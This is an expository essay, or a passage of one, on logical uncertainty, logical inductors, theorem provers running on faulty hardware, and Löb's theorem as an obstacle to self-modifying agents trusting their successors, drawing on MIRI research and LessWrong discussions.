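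The price may stay near 10 cents for a very long time. Once the list includes a proof that the digit is 3, a share in "the digit is 7" is worthless in every plausible world. Traders can then sell the share at any price above zero without risk, so its price falls towards zero.

Prices can also move before a proof arrives. Traders that use only the frequency of primes would accept 16 cents for "239,427 is prime". A trader that also adds up digits would sell at that price, because it has made money selling on other numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 3. *Logical Induction* compares this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting new ones before he could prove them.

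### Undecidable sentences

In MIRI's interview, Yudkowsky gave the primality of 239,427 and the Gödel sentence of Peano Arithmetic as examples of logical uncertainty. The probability that a logical inductor for Peano Arithmetic assigns to "239,427 is prime" goes to zero, because the axioms refute that claim. If the axioms are consistent, the probability it assigns to the Gödel sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

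A simple trader shows why the price of the Gödel sentence can't go to zero. The trader starts with a dollar, spends 50 cents on one share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on the next share when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price approached zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for no more than a dollar. The deductive process never refutes the Gödel sentence, so every day there is a plausible world in which each share is worth $1, and the trader would exploit the market. The price can't go to $1 either, because a trader could then exploit the market by selling shares as the price rose.

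Logical induction doesn't determine what the final price should be, and two inductors may reach different ones, so it doesn't give a single answer to Yudkowsky's question about the probability of the Gödel sentence. But it does separate uncertainty due to undecidability from uncertainty due to lack of time. In the limit of infinite time, an inductor's prices obey all the usual rules of probability, and every theorem has a price of 1. Yuan points out that credences like these are logically omniscient but can still express uncertainty about which structure satisfying the Peano axioms is the "true" whole numbers.

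The Gödel sentence is equivalent to the consistency of Peano Arithmetic, so an inductor never becomes certain that its axioms are consistent. But it learns to expect, by day n, no contradiction in any proof of up to f(n) symbols, for any computable function f, however fast f grows. For many purposes this is almost as useful as certainty, since no agent will ever read a longer proof.

### Trust in later credences

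An inductor also comes to trust its own later prices. Suppose its present credence in a sentence is low. Once it has learned how its prices work, its credence in that sentence will still be at least about 0.95 on the assumption that its credence on some later day will be above 0.95. It also doesn't expect its credence to rise or fall, because traders could then profit by buying or selling now.

The word "about" matters because some sentences refer to the inductor's own prices. One example is "on day n, the price of this sentence will be below 80 cents". If the price is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy; otherwise, it is false and they should sell. As n grows, an inductor's prices for such sentences approach 80 cents so closely that traders can't tell which side they will fall on.

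However, the later price in these theorems is a mathematical object, the output of a program, and is as definite as a digit of pi. A hardware fault can make the chip that runs the program store a different number. If an agent finds 0.95 in its memory on the later day, the self-trust theorems support a credence of 0.95 only if the chip has run the program correctly, and they give no reason to believe that it has.

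### When the chip gets a price wrong

Logical induction relies on exact computation both to set prices and to produce theorems, but it is much less sensitive to errors in prices.

According to *Logical Induction*, we can ruin an inductor's prices on any finite number of days, for example by setting them all to zero on the 23rd day, and the resulting sequence is still a logical inductor. Standard probability theory lacks this kind of fault tolerance because conditioning, its rule for learning, never lowers a credence of 1. An inductor's price for a sentence can fall from 1 on one day to a lower value on the next.

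The theorem assumes that prices on the other days stay unchanged, but in the algorithm each day's prices depend on earlier ones, so a fault could spread. It seems the algorithm would still recover, because one bad day can give the trading firm only a finite profit, and on every later day the algorithm would take the damaged prices into account and limit the firm's gains as before.

This tolerance is easy to achieve because the criterion ignores what happens in any finite period. A logical inductor may have absurd prices for its first trillion days. The result also doesn't cover a chip that keeps making errors forever. Suppose every price drops to zero on one day in a million. A trader could buy a share in "1 + 1 = 2" on each of those days and make a dollar each time, so its profit would grow without limit. The prices would then fail the criterion, even if they were correct on all the other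 days.

### When the list contains a false theorem

*Logical Induction* assumes a consistent set of axioms when it proves that inductors have good properties. Its theorems don't cover a fault that breaks this assumption, so what happens then has to be inferred from the paper's definitions.

Suppose a flipped bit adds "239,427 is prime" to the list on day 100, and a correct proof adds "239,427 is not prime" on day 150.

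1. From day 100, only worlds in which 239,427 is prime are plausible. A trader that had correctly sold shares in this sentence now appears to owe a dollar on each, and traders have a reason to push the price up towards $1.
2. On day 150, a plausible world has to make both sentences true. No world can do this and also obey the logic of "not", so there are no plausible worlds left.
3. The deductive process never removes a sentence from its list. There will therefore be no plausible worlds on any later day.
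4. To exploit the market, a trader's holdings must have no upper limit on their value in plausible worlds. Only the first 149 days now count. By then, any trader has made a finite number of trades, so its holdings do have an upper limit.
5. No trader exploits the market, whatever the prices are.

Every computable sequence of prices therefore counts as a logical inductor for this list, even one that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at nothing and "1 + 1 = 3" at a dollar. *Logical Induction* proves that an inductor exists for every deductive process, and this remains true here, but only because the criterion no longer excludes anything. Similarly, a single contradiction in classical logic makes every sentence provable.

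The algorithm would also fail at the step that keeps a trader within its budget. That step calculates a number for each plausible world and takes the smallest, but with no plausible worlds, there are no numbers to choose from. A programmer could add a rule for this case. If the rule stopped all trading, for instance, the algorithm would set every price to zero, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2".

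The algorithm is guaranteed to satisfy the criterion only for the list of theorems it receives, which in the agent's case is the corrupted one. If we judged the prices by the correct list instead, the criterion would still rule out absurd prices, but the algorithm might not satisfy it.

Some false theorems never cause a contradiction. Suppose the fault prints the denial of the Gödel sentence, which amounts to "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, this is false, but the axioms can't refute it. Plausible worlds remain, so the market is still a logical inductor, but for Peano Arithmetic plus one falsehood, and the price of that falsehood converges to 1. This may be a worse failure than a contradiction, which at least gives the agent a sign that something has gone wrong.

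An agent can't rely on avoiding every false theorem. If each printed theorem independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being false, the first 693,000 have an even chance of including at least one false theorem. Redundancy could reduce the error rate to Yudkowsky's 2⁻⁶⁴, which raises the number of theorems needed for an even chance to about 1.3 × 10¹⁹. But a list that started with one theorem on day 1 and doubled every day would exceed that number by day 65.

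### Taking a theorem back

The damage comes from the rule that the list never shrinks. If we drop that rule and the agent removes "239,427 is prime" on day 200, the list was wrong on only 100 days. On each of those days, a trader's holdings have a finite value in every world, so these days can't change whether the values are bounded. A trader therefore exploits the market judged by the repaired list if and only if it exploits the market judged by a list that was always correct. This means a false theorem that the agent eventually removes does no more lasting harm than a day of ruined prices.

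The agent still has to decide what to withdraw, because a contradiction shows only that at least one sentence on the list is wrong. With 239,427, the agent can find the error by dividing by 9 on another chip. With a long proof, the contradiction may depend on thousands of sentences, any of which could be false. And if the false theorem is the denial of the Gödel sentence, no contradiction will ever alert the agent to the error.

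Repeated errors are a problem here too. If new false theorems keep arriving, the agent may always have an undetected one on its list, even if it eventually withdraws each of them. The argument about finitely many bad days then no longer applies.

### Treating the theorem prover as a witness

Another repair is for the agent to treat the prover's output as fallible evidence rather than as a theorem. When the prover prints a sentence S, the agent records "my theorem prover printed S" as evidence about S, instead of adding S itself to its list.

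Let q be the agent's credence in S before the printout, and let e be the probability that the prover accepts a false sentence. Assume for now that it accepts every true one. A printout of S can come about in two ways. Either S is true, with probability q, or S is false and the prover has made an error, with probability (1 − q)e. After the printout, the agent's credence in S should be

q / (q + (1 − q)e).

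If q is 0.5 and e is 10⁻⁶, the result is about 0.999999, which leaves the agent with a doubt of about one in a million, roughly the prover's error rate. Other starting credences give very different results with the same prover.

| Credence in S before the printout | Credence in S afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999999 |
| 0.16 | 0.999995 |
| One in a million | 0.5 |
| One in a billion | 0.001 |

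The last row might describe an agent that has factored 239,427 on several machines and then sees its prover print that the number is prime. The agent should conclude that the prover has almost certainly made an error.

The prover can now print both S and its denial without inconsistency, because the printouts are just two events in the history of a machine. The same pair of sentences left the logical inductor without any plausible worlds. Suppose the prover is equally reliable about both sentences and its errors are independent. Whichever sentence is false, the prover made exactly one error, with probability e. The printouts therefore favour neither sentence, and the agent's credence returns to q.

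But no real prover accepts every true sentence. If this one did, its silence would show that S is false. Suppose that in the time available it can prove only a fraction a of the true sentences of this kind. The credence after a printout is then

qa / (qa + (1 − q)e).

If q is 0.5, e is 10⁻⁶ and the prover finds proofs for one in a thousand true sentences, the credence is 0.999. Doubt has grown from one in a million to one in a thousand, although the chip's error rate is the same, because errors make up a larger share of the printouts when genuine proofs are rare.

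In this formula, the combined effect of hardware error and logical ignorance on the agent's credence depends only on the ratio e/a, where e is how often the machine accepts a falsehood and a is how much the agent can prove in time. A tenfold rise in the chip's error rate has the same effect as a tenfold drop in the number of truths the prover can reach. This gives some support to the idea that the two problems have the same formal description. But the agent still has to estimate the two quantities in different ways. Testing chips gives information about e, but to estimate a the agent has to know how hard the sentences are.

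This repair also needs a value for q, the prover's error rate. Logical inductors, which might otherwise supply one, are hard to combine with the repair. Suppose the deductive process lists only sentences of the form "the prover printed S". A world in which the prover printed S and S is false then stays plausible forever. A trader that buys S after the printout is never guaranteed a dollar, so the logical induction criterion no longer forces the price of S towards 1. The deductive process also never establishes which printed sentences are true, so the market can't learn the prover's error rate, and q has to come from another source.

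Treating the prover's printouts only as evidence therefore protects the agent from false theorems, but it also removes the settled bets from which an inductor learns. As a compromise, the agent could treat as settled only theorems that have passed many independent checks, and treat all other printouts as evidence. The inductor could then learn from the checked theorems, but one false theorem among them could still ruin the inductor.

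### Observations that are less than certain

Even with this repair, the agent assumes that the prover printed S, but it reads the printout from a memory that can also fail.

In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argues that a Bayesian can learn from experience without becoming certain of anything. His best-known example is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. The glimpse makes green more likely and blue less likely, but it may not make the observer certain of any statement. Jeffrey's rule for such cases is to work out what one's credence in a claim would be if the observation were correct and if it were not, then average the two, weighting each by one's credence in that possibility.

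Suppose the agent's log records a printout of S, and the agent is 0.999 sure that the record is correct. With q at 0.5 and a prover that accepts every true sentence, the agent's credence in S is 0.999999 if there was a printout and 0 if there wasn't. The weighted average is about 0.999. The agent's doubt about the log is far larger than its doubt about the prover, so a better prover would hardly raise its credence in S.

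Jeffrey's general view that learning need not involve any certainty is called radical probabilism. Abram Demski, a coauthor of *Understanding Trust*, has applied it to machine reasoning. He doubts that logically uncertain agents can draw a sharp line between observations and internal conclusions. The result of a long calculation is new information to an agent that couldn't have predicted it, much as a picture from a camera is. The agent could assign each result a degree of confidence and raise it when other machines got the same answer. It could then rerun a calculation only when the extra confidence was worth the computing time, instead of running everything a fixed number of times. Yudkowsky had hoped for a similar gain in efficiency from programs that accept some chance of error.

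The opposing view is that a clear boundary is good engineering. A camera may be unreliable, but the agent can treat the bits it received as given and reason about what probably caused them. Redundant hardware should catch faults inside the reasoning system, because a system that tried to reason about every possible fault in its own reasoning would never finish. Radical probabilism doesn't remove the boundary, because some part of the machine still has to turn a signal into a change of credence, and a fault in that part directly affects the result.

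For hardware error alone, the engineering view seems right, at least while redundancy is practical and the copies don't share a fault. It is weaker on logical uncertainty, because the usual rule of learning from certain observations doesn't adequately explain what an agent learns by thinking. Logical induction is closer to Jeffrey's rule, which allows evidence to be uncertain. Its prices change as traders buy and sell, and they can fall again after reaching 1. It treats only the list of theorems as certain, and a hardware fault does the most damage there.

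### The designer of the reliable machine

The theory of fault-tolerant computing makes the opposite assumption. Von Neumann let every part of his machine fail, but he took his own mathematics as certain. He calculated that each bundle needs about 14,000 wires, and the machine is only as reliable as he expected if that calculation is correct. His error formulas have no term for the chance that he made a mistake in deriving them. The chance of such a mistake isn't negligible, since the division table in Intel's Pentium was wrong before any factory had built the chip.

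Logical induction describes a reasoner with limited computation and assumes that its hardware makes no errors. Fault-tolerance theory allows for hardware errors but assumes that the designer has no uncertainty about the mathematics. A self-modifying agent that designs its own copies can rely on neither assumption. It could treat "this design fails less than once in 2⁶⁴ runs" as another sentence and assign it a probability. That probability would depend on theorems about the design, which the agent's current hardware would have to output correctly.

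## Would replacing proof with probability solve both problems?

If an agent can assign a probability to "this design fails less than once in 2⁶⁴ runs", perhaps it could do the same with everything it now tries to prove. An agent that was never certain of anything might avoid three difficulties. A faulty chip misleads an agent most when the agent is certain that the chip's output is correct. An agent that accepts only proofs can't judge which factors of 239,427 are likely until it has factored the number. And Löb's theorem stops an agent from trusting a successor if the agent requires a proof that whatever the successor proves is true.

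### A self-rewriting machine on an unreliable chip

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving that making it now will bring more utility than leaving the code alone. Its axioms describe the machine it runs on. For example, one might state that the counter holding the position of the current instruction goes up by one at each step unless the program calls for a jump. The program can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, which make it impossible to add an incorrect theorem.

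That guarantee depends on the axioms about the hardware being true. Suppose a particle strikes the processor and the counter goes up by two. If the program can use its own records in proofs, it now has a record of the counter that contradicts an axiom. From that contradiction it can deduce anything, including that any rewrite would be useful.

Schmidhuber briefly suggests describing the hardware with probabilities, as the machine already does with its surroundings. He thinks this may be the most realistic version, since all physical hardware makes errors. The program's proof verifier would then have to account for the fact that "there is no such thing as a certain theorem". He adds that probabilities avoid some problems of consistency. If the axiom gives the counter a 0.999999 chance of going up by one, a jump of two is unlikely but doesn't contradict the axiom.

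But a probability inside a theorem is different from the probability that the theorem is true. The program might prove from axioms about error rates that a rewrite has a 0.999 chance of being useful. The same unreliable chip produced that proof, so the program shouldn't be certain of the figure. It needs a rule for how far to trust its own proofs, and Schmidhuber doesn't give one. The formula for a fallible theorem prover would supply one, but it requires the program's credence in the statement before it found the proof.

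The Gödel machine has no such credences. Schmidhuber accepts that a machine with limited resources can't profit from an improvement unless it can prove the improvement useful in the time and memory it has. His extension puts error rates in the axioms, which allows for hardware error but not for logical uncertainty. If a promising rewrite has no proof, the machine still doesn't assign a probability to its being useful, and passes it over.

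In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes estimating the probability that an AI system will fail and making it as small as possible, because it is so difficult to prove that the system will behave ethically. Imperfect memory is another reason to use probabilities. To use a proof, a machine has to store each line and read it back correctly when a later line depends on it. If each line of a million-line proof has a one-in-a-billion chance of corruption, the proof has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a corrupted line. An estimate of the probability of failure can include both this risk and the chance that the design is bad. Tests of memory chips help estimate the risk of corruption, but the chance of a bad design depends largely on what a program will do, so the agent needs a way to handle logical uncertainty before it can estimate the probability of failure.

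Hibbard also argues that definitions of AI need only finite sets, because the universe is finite, and that using only finite sets avoids the mathematical problems of infinite ones. In a world with finitely many states, an agent could in principle check a successor by going through every state, without a general proof that its logic is sound. But a memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, so a real agent that avoided the logical limit this way would not have time to finish the check.

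### Does any error rate ruin the argument?

In December 2013, a LessWrong reader asked Benja Fallenstein whether even a tiny chance of error in a theorem prover, which every real prover has, would ruin both the Löbian argument and the proposed ways around it. Another reader suggested that an agent should attach a probability to each theorem it accepts from another source. Trust would then weaken as the chain of sources grew, and agents would occasionally ask to see the proof.

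They were responding to a parable in which a student believes a theorem because her thesis adviser believes it, and she has carefully established that her adviser reasons exactly as she does. Her adviser likewise believes it because an earlier adviser did. History in the parable has no beginning, so the chain goes back forever and nobody in it has proved the theorem. Fallenstein pointed out that a sound proof system can't allow this. In her view, Löb's theorem rules out a real mistake, and a good solution would still have to ensure that the chain ends with someone who has a proof.

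A little distrust is enough to deal with the parable. Suppose everyone in the chain has the same credence c in the theorem. Each person thinks there is a 1% chance that their adviser's opinion is worthless, in which case they would return to p, the credence they would have had without it. Then

c = 0.99c + 0.01p,

and the only solution is c = p. The endless chain adds nothing to anyone's confidence. With complete trust, the equation becomes c = c, and every credence satisfies it, including certainty. So the readers were right that an error rate can make a large difference, however small it is. But here it removes confidence that nobody had earned. A self-modifying agent has the opposite need, because it is looking for a reason to trust its successor.

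### Deduction for the program, probability for the chip

Fallenstein had already explained how proofs could be useful on imperfect machines. In MIRI's August 2013 interview, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, she said that any practical AI would need probabilities and would not literally prove that its actions lead to good outcomes. She still expected it to reason about its own behaviour by first proving that a program has some property when it runs on an ideal computer, or on one whose error rate stays within certain bounds. It would then use error correction to bring the real computer close to the ideal one, and probability to estimate the remaining risk.

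Suppose the agent proves that its successor will never announce a false statement as long as the program runs correctly. It estimates a one-in-a-million chance of a fault in the successor's chip, and the same chance that its own chip corrupted the proof. The chance of a false announcement is then at most two in a million, whether or not the two faults are independent.

Fallenstein thought the agent would treat its less critical parts similarly. It might prove that its image-processing program always finishes within a certain number of steps. It might also prove that the program works under certain assumptions, and rely on experience to show that those assumptions usually hold.

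Proofs remain useful even when hardware makes errors, because the agent can measure the error rate, reduce it and add it to the final estimate. But the first layer still requires a proof that the successor never states a falsehood on an ideal computer, and the Löbian obstacle rules out that proof.

### Trusting a successor unless its chip fails

Proving only that its successor's announcements are true "unless a fault occurred" turns out to be just as hard for the agent as proving its logic sound, even though the goal sounds more modest.

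Let T be the axioms that both the agent and its successor use, which include Peano Arithmetic and some facts about hardware. Let F be the statement that the successor's chip runs without a fault. For any statement S about numbers, let □S mean that S has a proof from T.

1. The agent can prove that if F is true, the successor announces S only if □S.
2. To trust the announcement, it also has to prove that if F is true, then □S → S.
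3. Whatever the agent can prove on the condition that F is true, it could prove outright by adding F to its axioms. So T and F together prove □S → S.
4. Since proofs can be coded as numbers, □S → S is itself a statement about numbers. Suppose that F has no arithmetical content, meaning that adding it to T makes no new statement about numbers provable. Then T alone proves □S → S.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves S.

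Therefore, even if its successor is fault-free, the agent can trust it only about statements that the agent's own axioms already prove. The derivation doesn't use the probability of a fault, so the result is the same whether the chip fails once in a hundred runs or once in 2⁶⁴.

The assumption in step 4 seems safe if F is about particles and transistors. If F is true and the chip prints a remote digit of pi, the agent learns a fact about numbers that it had no time to work out. But the axioms already implied that digit, so the chip saves the agent time without extending what the agent could prove in principle.

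F can also assume more than working hardware. If an engineer defines "no fault" as "the successor never announces a falsehood", step 2 is trivial, and the agent can trust everything its successor announces as long as F is true. But F now includes the claim that the successor's logic is sound. The agent can't learn how likely that is by testing chips, so a failure rate measured in a laboratory no longer estimates the probability that F is false.

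Noise does interfere with Löb's theorem in one way. The theorem holds for any notion of provability or belief that meets the conditions set out in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. The system must be able to express the self-referential sentence used in the argument. If A and "A implies B" are theorems, B must be one too. Whenever the system proves something, it must be able to prove that it has done so, and it must also be able to prove that this always holds.

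"My chip printed S" doesn't meet these conditions. A noisy chip may print A and "A implies B" but, because of a fault, never print B. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to the printouts, as the LessWrong reader suspected. But this doesn't give the agent a reason to believe its chip, which might print a falsehood, so the agent still can't prove that whatever the chip prints is true. If the agent sets faults aside by assuming F, the chip prints only provable statements, and the derivation applies again.

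The agent could accept a high credence in step 2 instead of a proof. Suppose its credence that an announcement is true is 0.99 if the chip works, and that a fault always makes the announcement false. With a fault rate of one in a million, its credence in the announcement is 0.989999, compared with 0.99 for a perfect chip. Nearly all of the remaining doubt is about the successor's reasoning. The 0.99 that lets the agent go ahead is a credence in a mathematical claim, so it has to come from a theory of logical uncertainty rather than from an allowance for faults.

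### Is there a Löb's theorem for credences?

*An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, a 2012 post by Fallenstein, led to an early argument about whether credences would avoid the obstacle. The post describes a game in which each program chooses whether to hand control to the next. Accepting the next program doubles the score, and declining ends the game and keeps the winnings so far. Some programs self-destruct and lose everything. A safe program must therefore accept only programs that don't self-destruct and that accept only safe programs.

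Wei Dai, who had developed an approach to decision theory for AI, asked in the comments whether trusting a successor was just a special case of logical uncertainty. An AI may have to decide whether to search for a fast algorithm without being able to prove that one exists. If it can make that kind of decision, Dai saw no reason it couldn't also weigh the power of a successor's axioms against the risk that they are inconsistent, as a person would.

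Yudkowsky didn't see how calling a result uncertain would remove the obstacle, and asked for a sketch. Dai answered that a system which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements might have no equivalent of Löb's theorem, and asked what the equivalent would be. Fallenstein expected problems with self-reference to return "in a different guise" once someone had a definite proposal to test. She chose to work on proofs because she at least knew how to think about them.

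She gave MIRI a fuller reason the next year. Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results that derive a system's limits from its ability to describe itself. Another is Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell whether every program will eventually stop. Simple ways of reasoning with probabilities run into similar arguments, so she thought the problem was unlikely to disappear automatically. Nobody in the 2012 exchange had a worked-out theory of such probabilities, so Dai's question about the equivalent theorem went unanswered.

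In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote out what the equivalent would say and argued that it is false. If a system can prove "if my credence in S is at least 0.99, then S is true", it would have to be able to prove S. (Armstrong considered every threshold above zero.) His counterexample uses a contradiction, but 239,427 works as well:

1. The agent proves that 239,427 is not prime.
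2. It can prove that its credence in anything it has proved is very close to 1, and in particular above 0.99.
3. It can prove that its credences in a statement and in the statement's denial add up to 1. So it can prove that its credence in "239,427 is prime" is below 0.01.
4. It has therefore refuted "my credence that 239,427 is prime is at least 0.99". Since a false statement implies every statement, it can prove that if its credence is at least 0.99, then 239,427 is prime.
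5. If the equivalent of Löb's theorem were true, the agent could now prove that 239,427 is prime. A consistent agent can't, so the equivalent is false.

An agent that reasons only with proofs gets stuck at the third step because it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. An agent with credences can get past that step because the two credences must sum to 1.

Armstrong also found where the usual argument for Löb's theorem fails when credences replace proofs. The argument relies on the step from "L has a proof" to "it is provable that L has a proof". But an agent whose credence in L is at least 0.99 can be practically certain only that its credence is at least 0.99 minus some tiny amount. That amount can be arbitrarily small but not zero, and the last steps of the argument work only if it is zero.

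Removing the obstacle does not by itself give the agent a reason to trust its successor. The agent shouldn't hope to prove that every statement with a credence of 0.99 is true, because about one in a hundred of them ought to be false. It would be enough if the successor's credence of 0.99 in a statement justified the agent in holding a credence of about 0.99 too. Armstrong told a reader that agents could trust future copies in this probabilistic way without weakening their mathematics. But they would need credences that they could both define and compute, which he called far from trivial.

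The counterexample also assumes working hardware. Armstrong's credences, like a logical inductor's prices, are the values of a mathematical function. Whether a chip stores them correctly is a question that belongs to Fallenstein's second layer.

### A sentence about its own probability

Armstrong built on a result that Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had reached a few weeks earlier. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in a 1936 theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski showed that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is false", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. Christiano's idea was to let a language describe the probabilities of its own sentences instead.

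Probabilities lead to a paradox much like the one about a logical inductor's price. Consider the sentence "my credence in this sentence is below 0.3", and suppose at first that the agent always knows its credences exactly.

| Credence in the sentence | What the agent then knows | Credence it should have |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | Its credence is below 0.3, so the sentence is true | 1 |
| 0.3 | Its credence is not below 0.3, so the sentence is false | 0 |
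| 0.31 | Its credence is above 0.3, so the sentence is false | 0 |

The first and last columns don't match in any row, and they wouldn't match for any other credence. So an agent that knows its own credences exactly can't have a consistent credence in this sentence.

Christiano and his coauthors weakened the agent's self-knowledge very slightly. Under their reflection principle, if the agent's credence in a statement lies strictly between two numbers a and b, the agent is certain that it does. The agent can then have a credence of exactly 0.3 in the troublesome sentence. It is certain that its credence lies between 0.2999 and 0.30001, or between any closer limits on either side of 0.3, but the principle doesn't make it certain which side of 0.3 its credence is on. As *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains, the agent thinks there is about a 30% chance that its credence is just under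 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is just over. The sentence is true only in the first case, so a credence of 0.3 is right.

One of the paper's authors thought this a minor limitation. The agent can be sure that a credence is within 0.00001 of 0.7, but not that it is exactly 0.7. Programmers already accept a similar limitation when they avoid testing whether two stored decimals are exactly equal.

The new logic also treats the opposite kind of sentence differently. The logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Löb's theorem shows that it is, because such a sentence automatically satisfies the theorem's condition. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, a later post, grew out of an attempt to find a probabilistic Löb's theorem that would settle "this sentence is probably true" in the same way. But the reflection principle allows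 more than one answer. If "probably" means "with a credence above 0.5", an agent can be certain that the sentence is true or certain that it is false, and be right either way.

*How to express self-referential probability* takes another approach, based on Saul Kripke's theory of truth. It can leave the probability of a self-referential sentence undetermined, so that one can assert only that it lies from 0 to 1. This avoids choosing an arbitrary number, but it wouldn't help an agent that had to bet on such a sentence.

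### Why the imprecision is not a fault rate

The imprecision in the reflection principle is different from the noise in a real chip, so we can't assume that imperfect hardware supplies what a self-trusting agent needs. A chip's fault rate is a definite number, such as one in a million, which engineers can measure and reduce. The imprecision in the reflection principle is smaller than every positive number and would be there even on a perfect machine. It also involves no mistake, since the agent's credence is 0.3 and everything it is certain of about that credence is true.

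If "credence" meant the number in the agent's memory, allowing for an ordinary fault would violate the principle. Flipping the first binary digit after the point turns 0.3 into 0.8. An agent that assigns this a one-in-a-million chance on each run can't be certain that the stored number is between 0.2999 and 0.30001, but the principle requires it to be certain.

Rare faults don't resolve the paradox either. Suppose the sentence is "the number my memory holds for this sentence is below 0.3", and the memory stores the wrong number once in a million times. If the agent tries to store 0.29, the sentence is almost certainly true, so the agent's credence in it should be about 0.999999. If the agent tries to store 0.3, the sentence is almost certainly false. No number it tries to store matches the credence it should have, and the faults only change the 1 and the 0 in the table by a millionth.

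A different kind of noise does work. Suppose the memory adds a random amount to every number, anywhere from −0.01 to +0.01 with equal probability. If the agent tries to store about 0.3039, the result will be below 0.3 about 30.39% of the time, which matches the intended number. This works because the chance that the sentence is true now falls gradually as the intended number rises, so the two must be equal at some value. The proof behind the reflection principle also depends on such a value, called a fixed point. But a designer would have to add this noise on purpose, and the paradox would return in a sentence about the number the agent intended to store.

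The theory of self-referential probability and the theory of unreliable chips both use numbers between 0 and 1, but to measure different things. An agent could need both the reflection principle to govern its ideal credences and a fault rate to describe how well its memory preserves them.

### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* proves that suitable credences exist, but it acknowledges that the proof doesn't show how to compute them and that nobody had yet worked out how an agent would use them to approve a successor. Logical inductors later provided credences that a program can compute and that come to trust their own later values, although only in the long run and on working hardware.

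Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, doubted that the obstacle deserved so much attention. In a LessWrong discussion in late 2013, he pointed out that people predict their own future behaviour fairly well despite Löb's theorem. Computer scientists also routinely prove facts about programs, although no method can do this for every program. An agent that designs its own modifications can choose ones that are easy to verify.

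Steinhardt suggested dividing the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and listing every move between groups that a modification might allow. The list can safely include moves that never happen. For a cleaning robot, the groups might be "far from the stairs", "near the stairs" and "fallen". If the list for a new program includes moves between the first two groups but none to "fallen", the robot is safe. This is quick to check and doesn't require the robot to trust any logic as strong as its own.

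Fallenstein replied that the objection confused the Löbian obstacle with a different limit, that some strange programs can't be analysed by any method. The Löbian obstacle arises even with the most ordinary modification, a successor that keeps the rule of acting only on what it has proved. She also doubted that people were a reassuring example, since they have never had to preserve their goals while redesigning their own brains.

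In Steinhardt's method, the list of moves can cover whatever the cleaning robot might believe, as long as some part of the program keeps it off the stairs regardless. But if a successor's safety depends on its beliefs being true, the list has to include what happens when it acts on a false theorem, because leaving that out would assume that its logic is sound. The method therefore avoids the obstacle for successors that a simple safeguard can control, which may be most of those an engineer would want to build, but not for one valued for judgements that nobody can check beforehand.

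By 2016 the disagreement had narrowed. An anonymous reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, thought that self-trust was probably not a problem for agents that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with most of this and noted that people more or less manage to trust themselves. But he thought the question still mattered. Practical systems will use rules of thumb, and a rule of thumb will probably work badly if it approximates a method that fails when it reasons about itself.

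The reviewer's suggestion comes closest to treating hardware error and logical uncertainty as one problem. If an agent finds that 999 of its last 1,000 conclusions were right, it can give the next similar one a credence of about 0.999 without knowing whether the exception came from a flipped bit or a bad rule of thumb. But it has to check those conclusions by some independent means, because otherwise the same fault could affect both the conclusions and the check. It also has to expect the next case to resemble the earlier ones, so a record of sums and factorisations gives it little evidence about whether to build a successor smarter than anything it has built before.

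## Do the two kinds of error build up alike over many self-modifications?

If an agent gets 999 of every 1,000 conclusions right and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 37% chance of getting the next 1,000 all correct. A self-modifying agent may need to go much longer without a mistake. In the discussion below *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky said the aim was to allow a billion successive self-modifications with no significant independent chance of critical failure at each one.

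If each rewrite has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance of surviving n rewrites is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. With a one-in-a-million risk per rewrite and a billion rewrites, the chance of survival is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵.

| Source of risk | Chance of catastrophe in 1,000 rewrites | In a million | In a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
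| One in a million at each rewrite | 0.1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 2⁻⁶⁴ at each rewrite | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| A single 1% doubt about shared axioms | At most 1% | At most 1% | At most 1% |

In the last row, the agent proves from the same axioms that each rewrite is safe, and its only doubt is whether those axioms are true. If they are, the conclusions of all billion proofs are true. There is a 1% chance that they aren't, in which case every proof may be worthless, but that chance doesn't grow with the number of proofs. The one-in-a-million risk per rewrite does accumulate, and it passes 1% after about 10,000 rewrites.

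Hardware faults seem to accumulate, while doubts about axioms do not. But a chip has to check each proof, which brings a small independent risk back into the last row. Yudkowsky told one commenter that he would accept any method that gave a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per modification, provided its assumptions were true. The only way he knew to get a probability that low was to reason about transistors that rarely fail, and to prove that the code would still work if any one instruction went wrong. Another reader replied that a theorem prover on current hardware fails far more often than that.

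A failure risk of 10⁻¹¹ per rewrite would keep the total risk over a billion rewrites to about 1%, so the risk per rewrite doesn't need to be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Suppose each run has a one-in-a-million chance of a fault, and the code can tolerate any single fault, so that a failure takes two faults in the same run. If faults are independent, the chance of failure is about 5 × 10⁻¹³ per run, or 0.05% over a billion runs.

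### Shared faults and separate misjudgements

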